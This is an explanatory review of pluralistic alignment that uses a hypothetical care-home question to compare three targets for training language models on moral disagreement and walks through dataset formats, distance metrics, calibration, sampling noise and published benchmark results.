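# Three targets for training AI models on diverse moral judgements: matching a population, covering reasonable views, adopting a culture's stance

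## Moral disagreement in data and three ways to train on it

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers shape its behaviour partly by asking people which of two responses is better, or whether some act is wrong, and training the model on the answers. Developers know what to aim for when people agree, but if six in ten call an act acceptable and the rest object, developers can't tell from the answers alone what the model should say.

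Researchers call work on this problem pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, proposed three targets for it. Under the distributional target, the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. Under the Overton target, the model responds with all the reasonable answers to a question. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Under the steerable target, the user names a culture, group or value, and the model's answers faithfully reflect it.

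A hypothetical question makes the differences easier to see. May an adult child move a frail parent into a care home to keep a job? Suppose that researchers ask large samples of people in two countries of equal size, offer three answers, and get these shares:

| | Acceptable | Only as a last resort | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Country B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

### What a moral dataset records

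The most detailed moral datasets have one row per judgement. Each row contains the item (a question or scenario), a respondent code, the answer, and facts about the respondent such as country, age or religion. A thousand respondents in country A produce a thousand rows for the care-home question, and about 600 of those rows have the answer "acceptable".

Few public datasets keep all of this. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) described four levels of detail. The least detailed datasets give one label per item. Others give the share of annotators (the people who label the data) who chose each label, and others give every individual label under an anonymous code. The most detailed add social and demographic facts about the annotators. Pooling the two countries gives shares of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so a single label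 would have to break a tie between "acceptable" and "wrong". The shares show a deep split but not which groups it divides. Individual labels would let a researcher find people who answer alike across many questions, but only the country column would show that the split is between the two countries.

Moral data come mainly from surveys, online forums and panels of annotators. Surveys have the advantage of sampling a known population, so the share giving each answer estimates that population's views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, list the survey collections that researchers use most directly for this work, including GlobalOpinionQA, which holds national answer distributions, and OpinionQA, which covers the United States and 60 demographic groups within it. They also warn that survey shares are estimates, sensitive to wording, answer order, translation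 and sample size. Sampling error on the 0.6 in country A is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and nearly ten with 100.

Forums supply far more judgements but give researchers much less control. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), by Russo, Nozza and colleagues, draws on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a personal conflict and readers rule on whether they behaved badly. The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 replies, roughly 30 per post, each with a verdict and a reason. They kept two verdicts, at fault and not at fault, which covered 98.6 per cent of all evaluations, and gave each post a consensus score from 0.5 (an even split) to 1.0 (unanimity). This format would remove the middle answer from the care-home question. The reference population is whoever happened to comment, not a sample of any country's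 population.

Annotated dilemmas are the most controlled kind of data, but they usually have the fewest judgements per item. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) took 500 short English scenarios from an older benchmark called ETHICS and had three people, out of a pool of five, judge each one. With three annotators the only possible shares are thirds, so a split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 cannot appear. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset on moral language and hate speech, had a single annotator for each of Persian, Italian and English, so it cannot record disagreement among speakers of any of these languages.

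A large dataset does not solve this problem on its own. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains 35,108 tweets, and 23 trained annotators marked which moral concerns each tweet expresses. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports that their agreement was low to moderate. But each annotator labelled on average only about a seventh of the tweets, and a few annotators did most of the labelling. With so little overlap, the study could not separate annotators' habits from the difficulty of the tweets they happened to label.

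### What a majority label removes

Dataset builders usually keep only the most common answer among annotators. The care-home item is then labelled "acceptable" in country A and "wrong" in country B. Both datasets lose "only as a last resort", which three in ten people hold in each country and which is the only view equally common in both.

That assumes the whole population votes. Real panels are small, so the label depends partly on chance. If we draw three annotators at random from country A and keep any answer that at least two of them give, the label is "acceptable" about 65 per cent of the time, "only as a last resort" 22 per cent and "wrong" 3 per cent. In the remaining 11 per cent, all three give different answers and there is no majority.

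Many researchers drop such items. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention* (2026), raters identified the moral emotion in pairs of YouTube news thumbnails and titles, 1,500 for Korea and 1,500 for the United States. The researchers took majority labels and excluded pairs without one, which left 1,276 Korean pairs and 900 American pairs. The American set lost more because its raters had agreed less (0.53 on average, against 0.75 for the Korean set, where 1 is perfect agreement). *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) filters deliberately. It starts from MoralChoice, a set of ambiguous dilemmas, and keeps only those where the annotators agreed that exactly one of the two available actions broke the relevant moral rule. This is sensible for studying how context affects clear cases, but nobody can use the filtered set to study disagreement about which rules an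 action breaks.

Majority voting can distort even the majority's own view. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), by Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, points out that two sentences with similar content can get opposite majority labels even when each annotator follows a consistent rule. A model trained on these labels has to treat the contradiction as noise.

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority label on data about sentiment, emotion and hate speech. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label (below 0.3 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In the sentiment data, White annotators agreed with the majority label slightly more than Black annotators did, at 0.42 against 0.37. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority voting typically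 defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. The sentiment figures support a weaker claim, because the racial gap, though statistically significant, is small next to the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.27), and the same test found no significant difference by gender or political affiliation. The study's figures do show that majority voting overrides a large minority of individuals, whichever groups they belong to. None of these tasks asked for a moral verdict, so the sizes of these effects may be different for moral judgements.

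A vote also discards reasons. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, annotators agreed with one another on the verdict about 88 per cent of the time. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they also ticked the principles at stake, such as harm, honesty or promise-keeping. The average overlap between two people's lists was only 0.42, where 1 means identical lists. Between people and the seven language models in the study, it was 0.35. Machidon and colleagues stress the gap between humans and models, but most of the divergence seems to be present among the humans already.

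People who agree on a verdict often disagree about why.

There is still a case for voting, because some of the one in ten who answer "wrong" in country A may have misread the question or clicked carelessly, and a vote removes such errors. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes separating real disagreement from noise as an open problem. Voting avoids this problem by treating every minority answer as a mistake, which is reasonable for questions about spelling but much less so for questions about duties to parents.

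### How a model learns from the answers

Developers build a language model in two stages. They first train a base model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using examples of instructions with good replies, and human preferences between replies. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that these preferences are the judgements of particular annotators, and that clients and project managers often decide which values those annotators should prioritise.

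At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually samples, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more likely options. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so a model that assigns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three care-home answers gives them in those proportions. At temperature 0.5 the proportions become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Near zero, the model gives the most likely answer every time.

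Whether a model learns the share of people giving each answer or only the most common answer depends heavily on the form of the data. The standard training penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that occurred. When a model is trained on individual answers from country A, predicting the true shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives an average penalty of 0.90, the lowest possible. An overconfident prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 1.26. If the model is trained on the majority label instead, every example is labelled "acceptable", so the best prediction is 1, 0 and 0. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) presents a post-training method that trains the model on many individual answers to the same task, so that predicting the true shares minimises the penalty. The method makes only one pass through the data, because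 this guarantee weakens once a model starts to memorise examples. Standard preference training has no such guarantee, because it rewards the reply that raters like better, regardless of how many people hold the view in it.

### The three definitions

The 2024 definitions use a model M, a question x and an answer y.

For the distributional target, Sorensen and colleagues take a group of people G and require that M be as likely as G to give each answer y to question x, or P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x). A perfect model for country A, asked the care-home question a thousand times, answers "acceptable" about 600 times, "only as a last resort" about 300 times and "wrong" about 100 times. A perfect model for country B swaps the figures for "acceptable" and "wrong". No single reply can pass or fail this test. Oddly, about one in ten users in country A who asked for advice would be told only that the move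 is wrong. Sorensen and colleagues see the main use in simulating or surveying a population, and doubt that the randomness suits settings where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

A model meets the Overton target when its output contains every reasonable answer, a set written W(x), either as separate answers or as one response that combines them. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Developers may add further limits, such as safety limits. If all three care-home answers are reasonable, a perfect response includes them all: some people accept the move when a family depends on the income, others accept it only after every alternative has failed, and others think a parent's claim outranks any job. An answer's share of the population affects only whether it is included, so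 the same response could be perfect in both countries. But if a 10 per cent share is too small to count as a significant swath, W(x) loses a different answer in each country.

The steerable target uses a set A of attributes, which can be cultures, schools of thought or particular values. Given a question x and an attribute a from the set, the model must produce a response that is consistent with a or follows from it. If a is the principle that children must care for their parents at home whatever the cost, the answer is clearly "wrong". If a is "country B", the answer is less clear, because "wrong" is the most common answer there but four people in ten reject it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people within the population a user names may still disagree, and suggest using the Overton window for such cases. A careful reply for country B would take the majority's stance and mention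 that a sizeable minority allows the move as a last resort.

### Two meanings of calibration

Sorensen and colleagues also call a model that meets the distributional target "well-calibrated" to its population. In the older and more common sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it correctly answers 90 per cent of the questions it answers with 90 per cent confidence. Checking this requires a correct answer for each question, and researchers commonly use the majority label.

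The two senses conflict wherever people disagree. If a model predicts country A's shares exactly, its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100 per cent, but its confidence is only 60 per cent. By the older standard it is 40 points underconfident, and it could improve its score only by misstating what people think. Baan and colleagues showed this effect on real data, using sentence pairs for which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They scored the human shares as if a model had predicted them. The calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary trained classifier. A standard correction cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03, but the average share of its probability that was misplaced relative to the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

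They propose judging calibration question by question against the human shares, which is the sense of calibration that matters for the distributional target. A 0.6 on "acceptable" then estimates the share of people in country A who would say so, not whether moving the parent is right.

### Whose judgements define success

None of the three definitions specifies whose judgements count. Wu and Bodhwani argue that the literature often conflates two choices: what the model should do with disagreement, and whose judgements decide whether it has succeeded. For the second choice, they distinguish between an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup defined by social or demographic attributes.

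The care-home shares show why a distributional claim needs both. Suppose a model gives country B's shares when asked about country A, and A's when asked about B. Averaged over both countries, its answers are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, exactly matching the pooled population. But for each country separately, half the probability is assigned to the wrong answers. A developer who reported only the pooled result would be reporting it accurately but hiding the model's failure on both countries.

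Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that stated both an objective and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some papers tested more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

| Target | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The zeros are tentative because one person coded the papers, with no second coder to check, and the counts cover only what the search found under strict rules. At least one paper could be classified differently. It presents itself as distributional but is in the Overton row because it measures coverage of human views, not how common they are. The zero for steering towards an aggregate population may largely result from the coding rules, since a request to adopt a general perspective need not name an actual population.

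The two Overton zeros look more substantial. Under these rules, no eligible study checked whether a model covers the views that people in a given country or subgroup find defensible. Such a test would need new data, because the care-home shares record only which answer each person chose. Someone in country B who answers "wrong" may still think a decent person could answer "only as a last resort".

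## Measuring how far a model is from a population's judgements

The distributional target is the easiest of the three to test, because surveys already record the share of people who gave each answer, and those are the shares a model has to match. A researcher obtains an answer distribution from the model and computes its distance from the human one. Sorensen and colleagues suggested several suitable distances, and the choice among them can change which of two models is closer to the same population. The result also depends on how many people answered, whether the researcher pools different groups, and how the researcher obtains the model's distribution.

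### Four distances on one question

In country A, 60% of people find the care-home move acceptable, 30% accept it only as a last resort and 10% think it is wrong. P denotes these shares and Q denotes the model's shares.

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 60% of people in country A answer "acceptable", 30% "only as a last resort" and 10% "wrong", while a model gives these answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. TV is only 0.1, which suggests a close match, even though the model never gives the answer chosen by one person in ten. Wu and Bodhwani make the same point with a similar example, and recommend that researchers report lost answers separately from the overall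 distance.

Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the extra logarithmic penalty for predicting Q when people actually answer according to P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

For the model that never answers "wrong", the last term divides 0.1 by zero, so KL(P‖Q) is infinite. The reverse, KL(Q‖P), is 0.12. A KL figure therefore means little unless the researcher states the direction.

An infinite KL is a reasonable warning, but it causes problems in practice. One lost answer on one question makes the average over the whole benchmark infinite. If the researcher estimates Q from 30 samples, an answer with a true probability of 0.05 will be missing by chance about one time in five. Researchers can replace zeros with a tiny number, but then the result depends on the number they pick. In this example, 0.001 gives a KL of 0.37, and 0.0001 gives 0.60.

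Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q). It is the average of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). M is above zero wherever either distribution is, so neither term divides by zero. JS is also symmetric, and with natural logarithms it cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69.

TV, KL and JS ignore the order of the answers. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. If adjacent care-home answers are one step apart, moving 0.1 of the probability from "acceptable" to "only as a last resort" takes 0.1 units of work, and moving it to "wrong" takes 0.2.

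The table compares four models with country A, using natural logarithms:

| Model's shares (acceptable, last resort, wrong) | TV | KL(P‖Q) | JS | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.038 | 0.10 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.20 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.10 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | infinite | 0.164 | 0.50 |

Three of the four models tie on TV. By Wasserstein distance, 0.6/0.2/0.2 is closer to country A than 0.5/0.3/0.2, because the first model's misplaced probability is only one step from where it belongs. KL and JS rank these two models in the opposite order because they depend on relative errors, and losing 0.1 is a bigger relative loss from a share of 0.3 than from a share of 0.6.

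Wasserstein distance seems the most natural choice for graded moral answers because it gives a larger penalty for mistaking approval for condemnation than for mistaking reluctant approval for condemnation. But the researcher has to decide how far apart the answers are, and nobody has measured whether "only as a last resort" lies halfway between approval and condemnation. Some questions, such as which moral principle an act breaks, have answers with no order.

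The choice of metric can determine whether a method appears to bring a model closer to a population's judgements. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, collected ratings of 144 moral scenarios from 727 Americans, on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They tried several ways of getting a distribution from each model. With OpenAI's older model GPT-3.5, asking for percentages instead of sampling answers cut total variation distance from 0.65 to 0.47 but raised Wasserstein distance from 1.43 to 1.61 points on the scale.

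Readers also need to check what a paper means by "JSD", because some researchers report the divergence and others report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and they use different logarithms. For the model that never answers "wrong", the same error is a divergence of 0.038 with natural logarithms or 0.055 with base-2 logarithms, and a distance of 0.20 or 0.23. Dillion and colleagues use "JSD" for the distance. Their best figure for GPT-5 is 0.24, which would be roughly 0.06 as a divergence, so a reader who compared it with another paper's divergences would think GPT-5's error was about four times larger than it is.

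Correlation is weaker evidence than any of these distances. Suppose that 90, 50 and 10 per cent of people call three acts wrong, and a model gives 60, 50 and 40 per cent. The correlation is perfect, although the model is off by 30 percentage points on two of the three acts. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, but the total variation distance between the distribution of its repeated answers and that of people's answers was 0.54.

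### Scoring against single answers

Sometimes a researcher has only individual answers and scores the model on each one. Accuracy is the wrong score for this target. In country A, a model that always answers "acceptable" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60 per cent of the time. A model that samples answers in the population's true proportions agrees only 46 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore choose the first model, even though the second matches the population exactly.

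TV leads to the same mistake if the researcher computes it against one person's answer at a time. The distance is then 1 minus the probability the model gave to that answer, which averages 0.40 for the model that always answers "acceptable" and 0.54 for a model that gives the true shares. Baan and colleagues describe TV as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best average score by giving the true probabilities. This is true when TV compares the model with the full human shares, as they use it, but not when it compares the model with single answers.

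Log loss, the penalty used in training, is also proper for single answers. The true shares have a loss of 0.90, and any model's loss is that plus KL(P‖Q). A model with shares of 0.5/0.3/0.2 has a loss of 0.94, and one with 0.6/0.2/0.2 has a loss of 0.95. Both models that never answer "wrong" have an infinite loss, because they give zero probability to an answer that some people give.

The Brier score is a less severe alternative. It sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the actual answer, counting the answer given as 1 and the others as 0, so lower is better. Predicting the true shares gives an average score of 0.54, the model at 0.6/0.4/0 gets 0.56, and the one that always answers "acceptable" gets 0.80. The Brier score ranks the true shares best and stays finite, but leaving out a tenth of the population adds only 0.02 to the score.

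Neither score is easy to compare across questions. A perfect model's log loss is 0.90 on the care-home question but only 0.20 on a yes/no question with 95 per cent agreement, because people disagree more about the care-home question.

### Why calibration error can be zero for a useless model

Expected calibration error is the standard measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. As the previous section showed, a model that predicts human disagreement perfectly scores badly on this measure. It is just as easy to construct a model that scores well but predicts human disagreement badly.

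Suppose that 90 per cent of people call one act wrong, 10 per cent call another act wrong, and a model gives "wrong" a probability of 50 per cent for both. Both predictions fall in the same bin, with an average confidence of 50 per cent. "Wrong" is the majority answer for one of the two acts, so the accuracy is also 50 per cent and the calibration error is zero. The error is still zero if individual answers replace majority labels, because 90 and 10 average to 50. Yet the model's predictions do not distinguish a widely condemned act from a widely accepted one, and their total variation distance from people's answers is 0.4 for each act.

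Calibration error is computed from averages over a bin of questions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The question-by-question comparison that Baan and colleagues prefer avoids this. Besides TV, they propose two less demanding measures. One is the entropy (spread) of the model's answers minus the entropy of the human answers. The other is whether the model ranks the answers in the same order as people do.

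Entropy error and rank agreement can both miss large errors. If a model gives country B's shares when asked about country A, its entropy error is zero because the two distributions are equally spread out, even though half its probability is on the wrong answers. A model that gives the answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 ranks them correctly for country A but still has a total variation distance of 0.2. These measures are more useful for diagnosing what went wrong than for deciding whether a model meets the target.

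Measuring the distance for each question also shows where a correction helps. When Baan and colleagues applied the standard correction to their trained classifier, it made fewer badly wrong predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones, because the correction squeezed all the probabilities towards the middle. The average distance improved slightly and did not show the loss of nearly perfect predictions.

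### How much distance chance alone produces

The calculations above treat both sets of shares as exact, but shares usually come from samples, and two samples from the same population differ by chance. Even a model that matches the population perfectly will therefore show some distance from the people sampled, and researchers need to know how much before they call a model misaligned.

Take a yes/no question that splits people evenly, and a model that matches them exactly. A researcher asks 32 people and draws 32 answers from the model, which is about the number of verdicts per post in the Reddit data of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. The calculation goes as follows:

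- Each observed share of "yes" has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32), or 0.088.
- The difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of 0.088 × √2, or 0.125.
- The average absolute difference is about 0.8 times that, or 0.10. On a yes/no question this is also the TV.

If 95 per cent of people agree, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 0.054 and the average gap to about 0.04. The measured gap more than halves, even though the model matches the population perfectly in both cases. So if a study finds that models are further from people on contested questions than on settled ones, some of that pattern is bound to be noise.

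Adding questions does not remove this floor, because absolute differences are never negative and so can't cancel out. Collecting more answers per question lowers it, but only with the square root of the sample size. With a thousand answers from the model and a thousand from people, the floor for an even split is about 0.02. If the researcher reads the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling its answers, the only noise left comes from sampling people, and with 32 people the floor is 0.07.

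With 32 draws on each side, a perfect model has an average TV of about 0.12 on the three care-home answers, which is more than the exact TV of 0.10 for the model that never answers "wrong". TV alone therefore can't reliably distinguish the two models on one question. Checking for missing answers works better here, because a perfect model has only about a 3 per cent chance of never answering "wrong" in 32 draws.

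Several studies have measured a floor instead of calculating one. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, drew 30 answers from the true human shares on their survey questions and got an average TV of 0.115. The best models in their study scored about 0.23, so a score of that size is perhaps half as impressive a failure as it looks. (The two figures don't simply subtract, and the 0.115 applies only to distributions that the researchers built from 30 answers.)

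Baan and colleagues took 20 of the 100 human votes on each sentence pair and scored them as if they were a model's prediction. Two such sets of votes had almost the same pattern of errors, while the researchers' classifier had a very different one. The floor therefore explained very little of the classifier's error, and the classifier was a poor match for the human votes.

Dillion and colleagues randomly split their participants in half 1,000 times and compared the average ratings of the two halves. The averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario, and the difference was statistically significant in every split. Significance here means only that two samples of people are never identical. A "significant" difference between a model and people is therefore almost uninformative without a comparison between two groups of people.

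The same precaution applies when people write freely instead of choosing from a list. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared models with people on creative tasks such as thinking of uses for a rope. A human response counted as covered if another sample contained something close to it in meaning. A second group of people, of the same size, covered about 0.89 of the first group's responses. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on the task. The realistic standard is therefore about 0.89 rather than 1, and the models still fall well short of it.

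### How errors cancel between groups

The share of a pooled population that gives each answer is the weighted average of the shares in its groups. The model's error on each pooled answer is likewise the weighted average of its signed errors in the groups. Opposite errors cancel, so the pooled TV can be far below the weighted average of the group TVs but never above it.

Swapping the two countries' shares, as in the previous section, is the extreme case. A model is more likely to fail by ignoring the country and always answering in the pooled proportions of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Its TV is then zero for the pooled population but 0.25 for each country.

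Unequal group sizes make this worse for the smaller group. Suppose nine in ten respondents live in country A and one in ten in country B, and the model gives country A's shares for both countries. The pooled TV is 0.05, which almost any researcher would report as a success, but the TV in country B is 0.5.

The remedy is to compute the distance in each group before averaging, as Meister and colleagues do. An average of 0.25 could still mean 0.25 in both countries or zero in one and 0.5 in the other, so Wu and Bodhwani also discuss reporting the distance for the worst-served group. But splitting a survey leaves fewer respondents in each group, which increases the distance that sampling noise alone produces. The smallest group can therefore look the worst served just because it is small, so a subgroup's distance is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were surveyed in it.

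Errors on different questions can also cancel out when averaged. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5's ratings of the 72 older scenarios in their set were neither higher nor lower than people's on average, but its typical error on a single scenario was still close to one point on the nine-point scale.

### Three ways to get a distribution from a model

Researchers have to choose what counts as a model's answer to a survey question, and they use three main methods. They can read the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A, B and C immediately after the question. They can sample many answers, either by repeating the question or by asking for a long string of answers in one reply. Or they can ask the model to state what percentage of a group would choose each answer.

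Meister and colleagues compared these methods on five models from 2023 and 2024. They used survey questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people said how likely they were to read particular books. For sampling, they asked each model for a string of 30 answers. These are the average TVs from the groups named in the prompts:

| | Token probabilities | String of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
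|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Opus (Anthropic) | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Haiku (Anthropic) | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

A model that gave every answer the same probability would score 0.363. GPT-4 is much further from people than that when measured by its token probabilities, and is the worst of the three models with a figure in that column, but it is the best of the three when measured by stated percentages.

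A simpler experiment by Meister and colleagues helps to explain the gap. They told a model a coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities were far from the stated value, but its answers came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. So part of the gap arises because these models put nearly all their probability on one or two options even when they have the right numbers, rather than because they don't know people's opinions.

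Adjusting the temperature to flatten the probabilities lowered GPT-4's TV from 0.550 to 0.273. This suggests that its token probabilities contained a good deal of information about opinion but were overconfident. The same adjustment lowered Llama 3's TV only slightly, from 0.495 to 0.469.

Meister and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are misleading and underestimate the models. That is right for a researcher who wants to forecast public opinion, but much less clearly right for the distributional target, which Sorensen and colleagues define by how likely the model is to give each answer. Token probabilities and repeated samples come closest to measuring that likelihood. A model can correctly report that a population's answers split 60, 30 and 10 per cent and still fail the target by telling every user that the care-home move is acceptable.

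A string of answers is an in-between case, because the model can see its earlier answers and balance each new one against them. It can't do this when thirty users each ask once in separate conversations. A developer who wants the right proportions across users could instead ask the model for percentages and have ordinary software pick answers at random in those proportions. Meister and colleagues suggest this for simulations, and it seems the most practical way to use the information in these models.

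Dillion and colleagues found the same gap with newer models, though one of their comparisons is unfair. On the moral scenarios, GPT-5's TV was 0.54 when they sampled its rating 500 times and 0.27 when they asked it for percentages. But the sampling prompt asked for GPT-5's own rating, while the percentages prompt asked it to forecast other people's ratings. A model can give the same rating every time and still accurately forecast that people's ratings vary, so the two prompts don't have the same right answer.

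The second dataset, which contains moral questions about family life from a survey in 32 countries, avoids this problem because the sampling prompt told the model to answer as one randomly chosen participant. On responses pooled across countries, GPT-4.1 still had a TV of 0.52 when sampled and 0.13 when it stated percentages. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 0.55 and 0.24. The unfair prompt therefore cannot be the main reason for the gap between sampling and stated percentages. The survey results came out after both models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them, although earlier rounds of the survey may well have helped.

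Stated percentages are not always the better choice. In the moral scenarios, Qwen-3-32B, a smaller open model, gave usable percentages for only 81 of the 144 items, and those percentages were poor. Asking it for just an average and a standard deviation, then building a distribution from them, worked better.

A model's good score on stated percentages also needs to be compared with human scores. Meister and colleagues asked people to guess the opinion shares of various American groups, and the guesses had an average TV of 0.250. GPT-4 did better on the same two sets of questions, with 0.204. Meister and colleagues don't find this result very encouraging, because people are known to be bad at guessing what their political opponents think, and nobody would run a survey by asking one group to guess another's answers.

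The score also depends on what information the prompt contains about the group, which is another reason to report the prompt with the score. When Meister and colleagues named only the group, the models gave simulated Democrats a 25 per cent chance of answering that they were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12 per cent among real Democrats. Adding the group's actual answer shares on five similar questions greatly reduced the error. Such an improvement can be reported as a steering gain, which is the fall in distance from the group's answers when the prompt changes.

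### Context that should make no difference

Even when the method stays the same, a model's answers can change if the researcher adds text irrelevant to the moral question. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, assembled 60 short texts and images, divided equally into positive, neutral and negative. A positive text might describe a pleasant picnic, and a negative one a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, since these could reasonably excuse someone from a duty.

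They put these distractors in front of questions from three moral datasets and recorded the token probabilities of four models. Their main measure on MoralChoice was the probability that a model would choose an action that follows a moral rule over one that breaks it. When the right choice was clear, negative texts lowered this probability by an average of more than 30 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model.

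Most of that drop came from a small model handling a longer prompt badly, not from the unpleasantness of the texts. Every kind of text lowered Llama's score, including the positive ones, and the largest drop for any model relative to a neutral text was a little over 10 points. The emotional effect is smaller but fairly consistent. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements, negative texts raised Qwen3-4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" by over 15 points compared with neutral ones.

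GPT-4.1, the largest model in the study, was much steadier, and most of its shifts on Norm Bank and on posts from r/AmITheAsshole were not statistically significant. The other three models have only three or four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so we can't assume that today's leading models shift by 15 or 30 points. But even a 10-point shift is as large as the TV of the model that never answers "wrong", and a researcher who tests only one bare prompt would miss it.

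People's judgements may also depend on irrelevant context. Shaw and colleagues took this idea from experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and noise made them less so, although critics dispute some of this work. If the effect is real, the share of people who give each answer in a survey depends partly on the circumstances in which they answer.

Some apparent instability in models comes from the test questions. Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 moral scenarios and found that models matched people less well on the new versions. Dillion and colleagues showed these versions to new participants, who found them unusually confusing and disagreed more in their ratings. One described someone who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". Once Dillion and colleagues accounted for the confusion and disagreement, the drop in the models' performance was no longer significant. The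 models also did almost as well on Dillion and colleagues' own rewordings, which people could follow, as on the originals.

Shaw and colleagues reduced the effect of answer order, a known source of instability, by asking each MoralChoice question with the two answers in both orders and averaging the results. Researchers could also vary the wording and surrounding text, average across the versions, and report how much the distance changes between them. Readers need that range because a difference of a few hundredths between two models could easily reverse with a different prompt.

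## How closely models match human moral judgements, and how training changes it

One of the most direct comparisons of models with people on everyday moral conflicts is *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which uses verdicts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, or about 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model whether the main person's behaviour was acceptable and why, and they repeated the request as many times as there were human judgements. The score is the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that found the behaviour acceptable. On a question with two answers, this is the same as TV. These are the average gaps at temperature 1:

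| Model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.23 |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta), Qwen 1.5 72B (Alibaba) | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct (Databricks) | 0.34 |
| Answers drawn from all ten models | 0.22 |

These scores are worse than they look, because the best single model barely beats a program that tosses a coin for every answer or one that always gives the majority's verdict. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five bands by how far people agreed, with about 324 in each. If dilemmas are spread evenly within the bands, the coin-tossing program would have an average gap of about 0.26, and the majority-verdict program would have one of 0.25.

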